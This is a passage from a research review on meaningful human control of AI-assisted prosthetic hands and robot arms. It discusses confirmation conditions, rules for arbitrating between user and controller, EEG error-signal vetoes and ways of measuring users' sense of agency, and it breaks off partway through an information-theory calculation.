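These works agree, but they aren't independent. Calvert, Cavalcante Siebert and the co-authors, including van den Hoven, all work at Delft University of Technology. The researchers arrived at the four properties through discussions, not experiments, and nobody has yet shown that these properties prevent accidents with prostheses.

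### Is the concept too vague, or too easy to satisfy?

Wood complains that the works arguing most strongly for meaningful human control often don't say what it would look like in practice. Some versions require a person to control every attack. He calls these a ban in disguise, since they would also forbid long-accepted missile defences, many of which work without a person approving each shot. A prosthesis would have the same problem if the wearer had to confirm everything it did. The automatic slip controller, for example, would act too late to be useful.

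The four properties and Calvert's principles partly address the criticism that meaningful human control is vague, since they show designers what to look for. But they set no thresholds for things like the number of wrong proposals or the seconds of reading time. The concept is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for certifying one.

Wood also thinks that tracking is too strict a condition. He imagines that a thermostat keeps his office at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and that a visiting colleague may fall ill if the room is too cold. This risk is a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat doesn't respond to it. In Wood's view, he still controls the temperature and has simply forgotten about his colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses that control recklessly.

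A defender of tracking could reply that Wood and the thermostat form one system, which fails to respond only because he forgot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do count human operators as part of the system. The remaining disagreement is whether careless control is still meaningful. This matters for a wearer who had every opportunity to notice a bad grasp but confirmed it without looking. Wood would probably say that the wearer was in control but careless. On the tracking view, the confirmation did not provide meaningful control, regardless of who is to blame.

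A more awkward problem for anyone who relies on confirmation is that tracking may not require the user to do anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to be under meaningful control without always following the operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently follows those of other relevant people. They also deny that control has to come from someone close by in space or time. A prosthetic hand that always formed the grasp its wearer would have wanted, built by an engineer who understood it and accepted responsibility for it, would satisfy both conditions without the wearer ever confirming anything.

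Some of what a prosthesis does needs no approval from the wearer. The slip controller, for example, serves the wearer's wish not to drop things. But wearers may have reasons for choosing a grip that only they know. They may want to hold a cup by its body so that a guest can take the handle, or avoid using a finger that has been sticking since the morning. A camera can't detect these reasons, so the hand can respond to them only if the wearer can express them. Confirmation is one way to do so, though choosing from several grips or giving an instruction beforehand may work just as well.

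Pressing the button does not always make control meaningful, either. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people offload it. His main example of offloading is software that recommends military targets. The recommendation comes first and shapes all the thinking that follows, and people who trust the software more than their own judgment begin to defer to it. They then lose meaningful control, even if they still make every final choice. He adds that good design and training can prevent this. By contrast, an operator who knows a weapon's limits can control it even after launch, by deciding in advance where, when and against what it may act.

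If Wood is right, a confirmed grasp may involve less control than an automatic one. A wearer who knows that the automatic Hannes hand struggles with wide mugs, and so picks a narrower cup, has made a real decision about what the hand will do, while a wearer who accepts every proposal on a display has not. Wearers could also set rules beforehand, such as a maximum force or a ban on automatically grasping hot drinks. Wood assumes that the system stops learning once it is in use, so the argument would not cover a hand that keeps adapting to its wearer.

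### When the operator wears the device

In a military operation, the operator, the commander and the possible victims are usually different people. The user of a prosthetic hand is its operator and main beneficiary, and is often the person hurt when it goes wrong. None of the theories above was written for this case, so what follows is an inference from them.

Tracking is simpler in one way, because most of the relevant reasons belong to one person. The worry about machines making decisions over other people's lives and bodies is also much weaker when only the wearer is at risk, though it applies again when the wearer hands the tea to someone else. Making sure that somebody is responsible is more awkward, since it can mean blaming an injured person for their own injury. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against using people as scapegoats for systems they could not control, and a wearer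 who confirmed a grasp is easy to blame in this way.

The theories also tend to assume a supervisor with some training. US military policy, for example, requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators. Participants who tried the Karlsruhe hand had one minute to practise. A regular wearer would have far longer, but learning to use a hand is different from learning where its software makes mistakes. Wearers also have to attend to other things, such as the person they are talking to, and many movements leave them only a fraction of a second to react.

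Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be one's own suggests why a prosthesis might need confirmation when nobody consciously approves the grip of a natural hand. People have good evidence of what their natural hands will do, because they have used them all their lives and can feel when a grip goes wrong. A prosthetic hand's behavior comes from rules or data that other people put together. After a year of use, a wearer may know that behavior well enough to treat it as their own. Confirmation would then add little for the cup they use every morning, and more for an unfamiliar glass. This seems plausible but would need testing on long-term users.

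Surgical robots are a useful comparison because they too act on a human body with a person in charge. According to Calvert, who relies on a 2019 paper by Ficuciello and colleagues, these robots usually reproduce the movements of a surgeon, who supervises them directly and can override them at any moment, so the surgeon is clearly responsible. Ficuciello and colleagues also describe levels of autonomy for future robots. At level 1 the robot can constrain or correct the surgeon's movements, at level 2 it carries out tasks that the surgeon assigns, and at level 3 it works out how to carry them out. At level 4 it performs a whole procedure under supervision, and at level 5 it does so without supervision.

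A prosthetic hand that works out its own grasp resembles level 3, although only for a few seconds at a time. Its wearer may therefore be supervising a more autonomous device than most surgeons do, with far less training and a much cruder way to intervene. But after most failed grasps, the wearer only has to try again. Requiring the wearer to be as constantly attentive as a surgeon would be excessive for picking up a sponge, but much less so for a cup of hot tea.

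### What one confirmation needs

None of these works sets out conditions for a single confirmation. One way to derive them is to return to the test that users should confirm right proposals and not wrong ones, and ask what could make them fail it through no fault of their own. They might have no acceptable alternative, not know what the device is proposing, have too little time, or be unable to judge what they see. And if the situation changes after they confirm, they might be unable to stop the device. This gives five conditions, each of which has some basis in the literature:

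| Condition | Basis in the literature | What is inferred for a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A real alternative | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: a person without enough options may lack meaningful control | Refusing must leave the user an acceptable way to do the task |
| Knowledge of the proposal | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: the person needs enough information | The device must show whatever part of its choice could cause harm |
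| Time | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: time is part of ability | The user must have time to read, judge and respond |
| Ability to judge | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: responsibility must not exceed ability | The user must be able to judge this proposal in their present state, for example when tired |
| Power to stop or reverse | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: people need a reasonable way to overrule the AI | This power must last after the confirmation, until the movement is over |

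The requirement that the user have a real alternative is the easiest to dispute. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have brought about a different one. Someone who is offered a single grasp and gladly accepts it may well be responsible for that choice. But a confirmation is also supposed to catch mistakes, and it can't do that if refusing changes nothing, so the user needs a real alternative whether or not responsibility requires one.

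Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee that the user pays attention, but it does give them a fair chance to catch a wrong proposal. If a wrong proposal gets through when one of the conditions wasn't met, asking the user to be more careful will not solve the problem.

### A cup of hot tea

Suppose someone with one prosthetic hand wants to pick up a full cup of hot tea. The hand proposes to take the cup from above, which would put its fingers in the tea. A small display shows a picture of the planned grasp and how firm it will be, and the hand waits. The wearer sees the problem and tilts their forearm, and the hand then proposes a gentle grasp from the side. The wearer confirms this grasp and can still stop the fingers by relaxing the muscle. All five conditions hold in this case.

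Suppose the hand knows only the grasp from above, so tilting the forearm changes nothing. A wearer whose other hand is free can pick up the cup with that hand, but someone with no other usable hand must accept the bad grasp or leave the tea. Assessing the device alone would therefore not show whether a wearer has a real alternative. Manual control could give both wearers one. It was slower in the Hannes trial, but most people could put up with a few extra seconds for one cup of tea, if perhaps not for every object they pick up in a day.

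If the display shows only the word "cup", the wearer lacks the knowledge needed for meaningful control. They may confirm that the object is a cup without knowing that the planned grasp will put the hand's fingers in the tea. A picture of the grasp would prevent this, but it may leave out something else that matters, such as grip force. If the tea is in a paper cup and the planned force is suited to china, the grasp will look right in the picture but crush the cup.

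A complete display is of little use if it disappears too quickly. If the hand cancelled its proposal after half a second without a confirmation, the wearer would have less than half the time that users of the Karlsruhe hand needed on average. They could get their tea only by tensing the muscle as soon as the picture appeared, much like the operator who pushes a button when a light goes on. The hand would still wait for a confirmation every time, but the wearer would have no chance to refuse for a reason.

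Even with plenty of time, the wearer may be unable to judge what they see. A display that reads "lateral grip, 12 newtons" contains the information they need, but few people know whether 12 newtons will crush a paper cup. Showing "gentle" or "firm" would help, as would letting the wearer try the grip on an empty cup first. The wearer's ability to judge the display also varies during the day. Someone who understands it at breakfast may miss an obvious mistake in the evening, when they are tired and talking to a guest.

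Finally, the wearer may confirm a good grasp and then need to stop it. For example, a child might bump the table as the fingers close, making the cup slide to where the hand will knock it over. If the hand doesn't respond to signals until it has closed, the wearer can only pull their arm away and hope the fingers miss the cup.

A cancel signal that always opens the hand is safe during the reach but dangerous once the cup is in the air, because opening the hand would then spill the tea into the wearer's lap. During the lift, the signal should make the hand hold still, and reversing the grasp means putting the cup down first.

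## Can users correct the device when the AI chooses wrongly?

A user who notices a bad grasp still has to get the hand to change it. In many shared-control devices, the automatic controller keeps working during the correction and may undo it a moment later. Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses*, tested how much this depends on the rule for arbitrating between user and controller. They compared three rules on the same prosthesis, then introduced controller errors without telling the participants.

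### Three rules on one prosthesis

Ten able-bodied people wore a motorised left hand, fixed to an adapter around their own. It could rotate and bend at the wrist, and open or close. The researchers wanted to study the rules rather than any particular software, so they gave both the participant and the automatic controller near-perfect control. Push-buttons inside the adapter registered which way the participant was moving their real hand, and an armband that measured muscle activity set the speed. The automatic controller tracked the hand and the objects with a motion capture system, then moved the wrist to the position the participant had used earlier for the same object. The participant closed the fingers.

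The rules differed in when the controller could act:

- **Sequential:** The controller moves the wrist only while the user gives no command. Any command, even one to close the fingers, turns it off completely. It comes back 1.5 seconds after the user's last command.
- **Simultaneous:** The controller works only while the user is commanding a joint, and it moves the other joints. If the user opens the hand, for example, the controller adjusts the wrist. When the user stops, the controller stops too.
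- **Continuous:** The controller works all the time, except on the joint that the user is commanding. It takes that joint back 1.5 seconds after the user stops.

Participants had to grasp a box or a cylinder from a given side as fast as they could. Meanwhile, a tone sounded until they pressed a button with their other hand. Slower presses suggested the prosthesis was taking more of their attention. They did the task under each rule with a correct controller and with controllers that were off by 30 and 60 degrees. They also did it with manual control alone.

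When the controller was right, participants were faster with all three rules than with manual control, and they had to command the device less. The simultaneous rule was slower than the sequential one, probably because participants had to command something to get any help. They often told a fully open hand to open so that the wrist would move.

Errors changed the picture:

| | Sequential | Simultaneous | Continuous |
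|---|---|---|---|
| Median increase in time with errors | 3.1 s | 6.3 s | 9.1 s |
| Speed at 30°, compared with manual control | Not slower | Slower | Not slower |
| Speed at 60°, compared with manual control | Slower | Slower | Slower |
| Time spent giving commands at 60°, compared with manual control | Similar | Longer | Longer |
| Reaction to the tone at 60°, compared with manual control | Similar | Slower | Slower |

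An error of 30 degrees is realistic, since the worst vision-language model that Karaali and colleagues tested was off by more than that on average. With an error of 60 degrees, participants would have been faster without automation, whichever rule they used.

### Why the sequential rule held up best

Suppose the controller has both rotated and bent the wrist too far. Under the simultaneous rule, the user fixes the rotation and then starts to correct the bend. That command reactivates the controller, which rotates the wrist back to the wrong position. The prosthesis can rotate at 78 degrees per second, so it can undo a 60-degree correction in less than a second. Mouchoux and colleagues recorded this happening to a participant, who had to correct two joints repeatedly until the hand reached an acceptable position. Closing the fingers also counts as a command, so the wrist can start moving just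 as the user tries to grasp something.

The continuous rule causes the same problem 1.5 seconds later, when the controller resumes control of each corrected joint. Under the sequential rule, the controller stays off while the user fixes the rotation, fixes the bend and closes the fingers.

However, the controller stays off only until the user pauses for 1.5 seconds. Someone who corrects the wrist and then stops to look at it, or to answer a question, may see the wrist turn back. The controller could instead stay off until the grasp is over or the user asks for it again, but the experiment did not include such a rule.

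It also measured how quickly people corrected the hand, not how often they overlooked an error. The screen showed them which side to grasp from, so they had a clear idea of the right position. Within each condition, the controller was wrong by the same amount every time, so they could get used to the error. A real camera system may be right twenty times and then wrong once, when the user has stopped expecting mistakes.

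The push-buttons also couldn't mistake one correction for another, as a muscle classifier can. With a classifier, a wearer who tries to rotate the wrist back might open the hand instead, and would then have two errors to correct. Mouchoux and colleagues point out that amputees could not use the push-buttons, and that people who rely on a prosthesis every day may have different priorities. The errors affected only the wrist angle, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with the wrong grip or the wrong object.

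A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which amputees had to correct deliberately wrong AI choices, though some may exist. *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* examined how people experience an arm that moves by itself, but its participants were healthy people in virtual reality who could always see the target and so predict where the arm would go. Three amputees used the automatic Hannes hand, but their success rate doesn't show how many failures began with a wrong choice or whether they tried to correct those choices.

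### When the arm goes for the wrong object

Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, studied a system that inferred which object the user wanted. Two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting both arms and both legs) steered a robot arm through electrodes implanted in their brains. A camera recognised the objects on the table, and the software defined an invisible cone, 25 centimetres long, around the best grasping position for each one. When the user steered the hand into a cone, the software treated that object as the target and began to blend its own commands with the user's.

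The user's share of control shrank as the hand approached the object. According to Downey and colleagues' formula, it was about 99% at the far end of the cone, 25% halfway in, and 0.1% at the grasping position. If the software had picked the wrong object, the user could steer out of the cone and regain full control, as one participant does in a video published with the study. But halfway in, a command to steer away had only a quarter of its normal effect, so a mistake was easier to correct if the user noticed it early.

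The hand closed only on the user's command, so a user who noticed the mistake late could still prevent a wrong grasp by withholding that command, though this did not move the arm away. To let go of the wrong object, the user had to give a sustained command to open the hand. The software filtered out brief opening commands so that users would not drop things by accident.

One of the two participants, a 28-year-old man, also did a test with two identical cubes placed 10 centimetres apart. The researchers told him which one to lift but did not give the robot this information. With assistance, he lifted the right cube in 22 of 24 attempts, lifted the wrong one once, and knocked the right one out of reach once. Without assistance, he succeeded in 11 of 24 attempts, and none of his 13 failures involved lifting the wrong cube. His median time for a successful attempt was 8.3 seconds with assistance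 and 26.3 seconds without it. The assistance may have introduced a new kind of mistake while preventing many others, but one wrong lift is weak evidence of this.

Downey and colleagues did not report how often the software first reached for the wrong cube. Without that number, nobody can calculate the catch rate (the share of wrong choices that the user corrected in time). He could have caught at most one wrong choice if there were two, but as many as nine if there were ten.

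The same participant's electrodes were in a part of the brain that mainly handles touch, and the signals gave him poor control of the arm. In a separate test of moving cubes, he failed every attempt without assistance and succeeded in 46% with it. Downey and colleagues suggest that people with even weaker signals might need larger cones or fully automatic grasping. Either change would make the arm harder to override for people who already have the most trouble overriding it. An earlier system by Katyal and colleagues grasped automatically once the hand was near an object and, according to Downey and colleagues, gave the user no way to abort.

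### Who should win a conflict?

If the user's input always overrides the AI, a stray muscle contraction could make a prosthetic hand drop a cup of hot tea.

*Shared human-robot proportional control of a dexterous myoelectric prosthesis* (Zhuang, Sommer and colleagues, 2019) describes a prosthetic hand that lets the user override the controller when the two disagree by enough. The software estimates from muscle signals how far the user wants to bend each finger, and it follows the user until that finger touches an object. After contact, the controller bends the finger further to press more of it against the object. But if the user's intended position and the controller's differ by more than 50 degrees, added up over the finger's joints, the software follows the user for that finger.

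The user therefore overrides the controller only when the two disagree by a large amount. The researchers chose the 50-degree limit after preliminary tests and plan to replace it with a gradual transition. Three amputees tried the rule on a virtual hand. The rule helped them hold objects for longer, and they could still let go by relaxing. Only able-bodied people used the physical robot hand.

The rule treats a small difference as noise, which it often is. But a wearer who wants to loosen their grip slightly on a paper cup also produces a small difference, and the controller would ignore it. Since this version had only one preset force, the wearer could only squeeze the cup or let go.

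A stricter rule requires agreement before the device acts. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) comes close to this for robot arms. It uses brain signals, muscle signals and eye movements to estimate whether the user is ready to commit to an action, and combines this estimate with a check on whether the robot can do it. The evaluation replayed recorded signals on a robot arm, so no user was there to correct it. The estimate and the check can both be right when the choice is wrong, for example if the user is ready to drink and the arm can lift the cup, but the cup belongs to someone else.

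Clausen, Fetz and colleagues propose in *Help, hope, and hype* (2017) that every semi-autonomous system should include some form of veto. They write mainly about devices controlled by brain signals, and mention one that the user can override with deliberate eye movements. They also suggest that a user could be liable for failing to use the veto, much as a driver may be responsible for failing to brake. That seems fair only if the veto works about as dependably as a brake pedal. Clausen and colleagues say that safe use depends on how reliable the veto signal is and whether it can prevent harm in the circumstances.

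Each rule handles a wrong choice and a bad signal differently:

| Rule | If the AI chooses wrongly | If the device misses or misreads the user's signal |
|---|---|---|
| The user always wins | The user can replace the choice | An accidental command overrides a good choice |
| The user wins only large disagreements | The user has to make a large correction | Small misreadings do no harm |
| Both must agree | The device waits until the user agrees | A missed signal costs time, but a false one can start the action |
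| The user can veto | The action goes ahead unless the user stops it | A missed veto lets the mistake through |

A prosthetic hand can use different rules at different stages of a grasp. Waiting for the wearer and the AI to agree is harmless before the hand touches the object, but it doesn't help when a cup is slipping. While the hand is holding something, it makes more sense to ignore small disagreements, as long as the wearer can still loosen the grip. A veto is useful at every stage if the user has a spare control signal for it, but many users don't.

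### Could the brain supply the veto?

When people perceive an error, their brain produces a characteristic response called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can record (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a typical choice task, the voltage dips about 80 milliseconds after the error, and a larger rise follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The response is involuntary, so a device that detected it could in principle stop a wrong grasp before the user did anything.

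*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies in which people worked with robots. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because, if the robot erred in 30% of trials, a detector that never reported an error would be 70% accurate. The share of real errors detected and the share of correct movements interrupted are more useful measures for a veto.

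In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had fifteen people steer a robot arm towards a target. In 30% of trials, the arm suddenly stopped responding. If the software then detected an error signal, the participant regained control. The software detected 70% of the errors and gave false alarms in 13.2% of the cases without one.

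Suppose a prosthetic hand chooses wrongly in 1 of 20 grasps, and the same rates apply. Over 1,000 grasps, the detector would catch 35 of the 50 wrong ones and interrupt about 125 of the 950 right ones. Nearly four out of five interruptions would be false alarms, and few people would put up with a hand that keeps stopping unnecessarily. As the AI makes fewer mistakes, the share of false alarms rises.

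A more cautious detector doesn't solve the problem, because it misses more errors. In *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System*, a detector monitoring ongoing brain activity for error signals made incorrect detections in about 4% of trials but found only about a third of the signals.

Users also have little time to correct an error. *Human in the collaborative loop* reports that a complete error signal is detected around 500 milliseconds after the error, and the device then needs more time to check the signal and act on it. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, the detector used a stretch of brain activity that came about 0.45 seconds after the error and lasted 0.385 seconds. That might be fast enough for the Hannes hand, which waits two seconds between turning the wrist and closing the fingers, but it would be too slow for a hand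 that closes as soon as the AI has chosen.

The brain's response is also limited as a safeguard, because it occurs only when the user perceives the error. In one study reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues, participants did mental arithmetic while controlling a robot arm, and harder arithmetic weakened their error signals. In another, the signals weakened as participants grew bored. Someone who is busy or bored is also more likely to forget to veto by hand, so both safeguards could fail at the same time.

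Most of these results come from people without disabilities. *Feel Your Reach* describes a test with eight people with spinal cord injuries, whose error signals were weaker on average and more varied than those of eight people without such injuries. Detection was still better than chance for those with a clear signal. *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* (Usama, Niazi and colleagues, 2022) included eight amputees, who attempted wrist and ankle movements while a sham brain-computer interface gave them feedback. The researchers looked for error signals in the recordings afterwards, so they did not test whether a device could stop in time. The study also did not involve an AI choosing a grasp.

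An unreliable error signal can still be useful if the device responds by slowing down instead of stopping. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) worked with four people who moved a computer cursor through brain implants. When the software detected an error, it cut the cursor's speed to 30% while the participant remained free to correct the movement, and this improved their control. The errors came from decoding the participants' own commands, not from an AI's choices, and implants give much clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp. But a prosthetic hand could also respond to a suspected error by closing its fingers more slowly. This would give the wearer time to stop the hand by tensing a muscle if the error was real, and would delay the grip only briefly if it wasn't.

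Reading a second signal from the user also helps. In one of the reviewed studies, people supervised a robot that chose where to drill. In a test with two participants, the brain-signal detector was right only about 54% of the time. The robot still reached the correct target in 97.3% of cases, because the supervisors could also correct it with hand gestures, which the software detected from their muscle activity.

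An error check can also work without brain signals. *A dexterous soft hand exoskeleton restores intentional grasping* (Nassour, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) describes a motorised glove developed with a man whose right hand was almost completely paralysed. He named safety and feeling in control among his top priorities. The glove's software uses his weak muscle signals to estimate when he wants to grasp, and combines this estimate with motion data and a machine-learning step that corrects errors. In a test where a game prompted him to grasp, the system detected 97.1% of his attempts. That figure doesn't measure how often the glove would close by mistake, because it covers only the grasps he intended.

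## How can the user's control be measured?

Someone picking up a cup with a prosthetic hand may feel in control of it, influence what it does, and use that influence to get the grasp they want. These do not always occur together, so anyone testing a device needs to know which of the three they are measuring. If the hand always guesses the right grasp, the wearer may feel in control without having influenced the grip. A wearer who impatiently rejects good grasps influences the hand but gains nothing from it. Another may correct every bad grasp and still not feel in control.

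### Ratings and time judgements

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling an action. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much they felt in control. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people may give the answers they think researchers want. Someone trying a new prosthetic hand in front of the engineers who built it may well report more control than they felt.

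Another measure, intentional binding, does not involve asking people about control. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they usually judge the delay to be shorter than it was. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original method, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. They report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone, both when each happens alone and when the tone follows the key press. Suppose someone places the key press 15 milliseconds later when a tone follows it than when it happens alone, and places the tone 45 milliseconds earlier when it follows a key press. Their binding score is 60 milliseconds, the total amount by which the perceived delay has shrunk.

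Researchers disagree about what this score means. According to *Beyond the “urge to move”*, binding does not occur when a magnetic pulse to the brain triggers the movement, which suggests that binding depends on acting deliberately. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that this research had methodological flaws and that newer experiments found comparable binding without intended actions. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* reports that binding even occurs when people watch someone else act. Binding may only reflect a general tendency to perceive a cause and its effect as close together.

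If so, binding is weak evidence of control over an AI's choice, because a wearer who confirms a bad grasp without looking still causes the hand to close. Binding also depends partly on results, since *It's Not My Fault* found that it was weaker when an action had negative consequences. Most agency experiments use quick actions with a single result, as *Time for Action* points out, whereas grasping a cup takes several seconds. For prostheses and robot arms, ratings are probably a better measure than binding, even though politeness can bias them.

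### A robot arm with five levels of assistance

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) used ratings to study how assistance affects the sense of agency. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm with a joystick to pick up a small can of tomato paste. The software was given the target object and calculated a straight path to it. It then blended its command with the participant's, using the formula in which α is the robot's share.

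Only the direction was blended in this way. Participants set the speed with the joystick, and the arm moved only while they were using it. Even when α was 1 and they had no control over the direction, they could still stop the arm.

Each participant made five pairs of grasps without knowing α. After each pair, they said which grasp had involved more assistance. Most could tell when the two values of α differed by 0.2 or more, but not when they differed by 0.1. They also rated four statements about the second grasp on a five-point scale:

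- The arm had obeyed their will.
- They had controlled its movement.
- It had not moved as they intended.
- They had caused the movement.

Over the five pairs, each participant rated one grasp at each of five levels of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Agency ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. The differences between 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not statistically significant, so most of the fall came in the middle of the range. A study of this size could easily have missed a small difference at either end.

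Higher ratings also tended to come with longer, less efficient paths (correlation 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Collier and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between efficiency and the sense of agency, though some grasps with high α had both a nearly straight path and a rating above the midpoint.

The correlation doesn't show that taking a longer path makes people feel more in control. It pools grasps from all five levels of α, and raising α both straightened the path and lowered the ratings, which is enough to produce a correlation. Among grasps with the same α, longer paths could even go with lower ratings, since someone who steers clumsily may take a longer path and feel less in control. The software was also always right about the object, so the ratings don't show how people feel when an AI chooses wrongly.

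### The disagreement angle

People give ratings after they have finished, which is too late for a device to adjust its assistance during a movement. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a measure that software can calculate continuously: the angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the arm moves.

Suppose the user pushes the joystick straight forward while the software wants to go straight to the right, and the two commands are equally strong. The angle then depends on α:

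| α | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 18° |
| 0.5 | 45° |
| 0.75 | 72° |
| 1 | 90° |

If the software's command also points forward, the angle is 0° whatever the value of α. The angle therefore measures how much the assistance changes the user's movement, not how much of the command comes from the software.

The idea comes from the comparator model, in which people compare the result they expected from an action with what they perceive, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. In the experiment, large angles mostly went with low ratings, as the model predicts. Collier and colleagues claim only that the angle could stand in for one component of the sense of agency, the immediate feeling of control as opposed to a considered judgement about it.

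The disagreement angle misses some losses of control. In the earlier example with two cups, the user steered left at 10 centimetres per second while the software steered right at the same speed. If α had been 0.4, the arm would have moved left at only 2 centimetres per second. The angle would have been 0°, although the user would have lost four-fifths of their speed. This can't happen in Collier and colleagues' system, where the joystick sets the speed, but it can happen in other systems. A small angle may also mean that the user has given up and is following the arm.

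A yes or no has no direction, so the angle can't be used for a hand that requires only confirmation. The nearest equivalent would be how often the final grasp differs from the one the wearer had in mind. The hand can't detect which grasp the wearer intended, but researchers could ask the wearer.

### What people chose when they had a dial

In the second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial, which they could turn before or during each attempt. Each participant made four attempts at picking up a thin water bottle and four at lifting a golf ball off a tee. The dial always started at 0.5.

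In 53.6% of the 192 attempts, the average α was at or near 0.5. It was around 1 in 20.3% of attempts and 0 in 4.7%. Participants never changed α after starting in 66.7% of attempts, and they changed it enough to notice the difference in only 15.6%.

These figures could mean that most people like an even split or that they tend to leave a dial where they find it. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced the result, and suspect that using the dial while steering was too much effort for many participants. Starting the dial at 0.2 for some people and 0.8 for others would help show which explanation is right. Similarly, a user who leaves an AI's proposal unchanged may prefer it or may just be leaving it as they found it.

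Collier and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. They cite a three-week study in which Kim and colleagues had people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm either manually or fully automatically. Automatic control took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. So disabled users can also want to keep control.

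### When assistance makes people feel more in control

Assistance doesn't always weaken the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square on a screen as quickly as possible. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away.

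The computer ignored 31.5% of commands at the shortest delay and 50.4% at the longest. With a delay of 400 or 700 milliseconds, participants still felt more in control with this help and reached the square faster. At 100 milliseconds, the help made no significant difference to either. Nobody had told them about it, and only one participant noticed that the computer was ignoring many of their commands.

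Wen and colleagues conclude that people infer how much control they have partly from how well they are doing, especially when they can't tell what each command has done. Delay also reduced the feeling of control separately from performance. With help, participants did about as well at a delay of 400 milliseconds as they did without help at 100, but they felt less in control.

Tiebosch's thesis describes similar results. Inoue and colleagues found that assistance strengthened the sense of agency even when participants knew they were being assisted, so people weren't just mistaking the computer's work for their own. Ueda and colleagues had people follow a moving target with a joystick and found that their sense of agency rose with the level of automation. But in a simulated air traffic task by Berberian and colleagues, the sense of agency fell as the computer took over more of the task, first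 choosing an aircraft's new heading, then also entering it, and finally also carrying it out.

Two differences may explain why the robot arm study and the dot study support opposite conclusions. Participants in the robot arm study knew about the assistance and could see the arm move somewhere other than where they were pushing. In the dot study, the computer only left out commands that would have made things worse, and the delay helped to hide this. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

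If this is right, people using slow prostheses may judge their control largely by whether the grasp worked. When a hand takes several seconds to choose a grip, its wearer has even less chance to connect a command with its effect than with the delayed dot. Good results could also explain why users of the Karlsruhe hand felt about as much in control as with a conventional prosthesis.

### Do agency ratings show that a device tracks the user's reasons?

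Tiebosch argues that these findings support the tracking condition for meaningful human control, under which control depends on whether a system responds to human reasons, not on direct operation. People keep their sense of agency when a machine serves their intentions, even if it ignores some of their commands. On Tiebosch's view, questionnaires and intentional binding could help check whether a device is under meaningful human control.

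Tracking, however, concerns what a system would do if the user's reasons changed, and a rating reflects only what happened. Participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment felt more in control with the computer's help. The computer helped them because they all had the goal it was designed for. If someone had wanted to steer to a different corner, it would have ignored the commands they needed.

Luck also affects ratings of control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), participants steered a dot to a target that changed colour unpredictably. An attempt succeeded if the target was white when the dot arrived, and failed if it was blue. Steering was almost identical in both cases, but participants felt more in control after a success. A wearer might likewise feel in control of a prosthetic hand when a bad grasp happens to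 hold.

The robot arm study also raises a difficulty for Tiebosch's argument, because participants' sense of agency fell even though the arm was heading for exactly the object they wanted. Tiebosch discusses a similar result with construction machinery, where assistance directed at a goal weakened the operators' sense of agency. Tiebosch replies that the operators may have had their own, equally good way of reaching the goal, in which case the machine needlessly ignored an immediate reason.

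That may well be true, and it would fit the robot arm too. But if a higher rating always counts as evidence that the machine served the user's reasons, and a lower one as evidence that it didn't, no result could count against the theory. To test it, researchers would need to establish separately what the user wanted, for example by asking before each grasp. They could then vary how well the device followed those wishes while keeping its success rate the same.

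Users' ratings of their sense of control are worth collecting because people may abandon a device they don't feel they control, however well it works. But a high rating doesn't show that the user influenced the outcome or could have changed it.

### How much of the outcome comes from the user?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure the user's influence without asking the user anything. It uses information theory to calculate how uncertain the outcome still is once the AI's output is known. The user's contribution ranges from nothing, when the output settles the outcome, to everything, when the output gives no information about it.

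The unit of uncertainty is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking out one of four equally likely grasps takes two such questions, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. In its simple form, the measure is:

user's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome and Y is the AI's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the AI's output is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward.

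Suppose an AI chooses among four grasps equally often. The user accepts 98% of its choices and otherwise picks one of the other three, each equally often. All four grasps remain equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 2 bits. The remaining uncertainty is:

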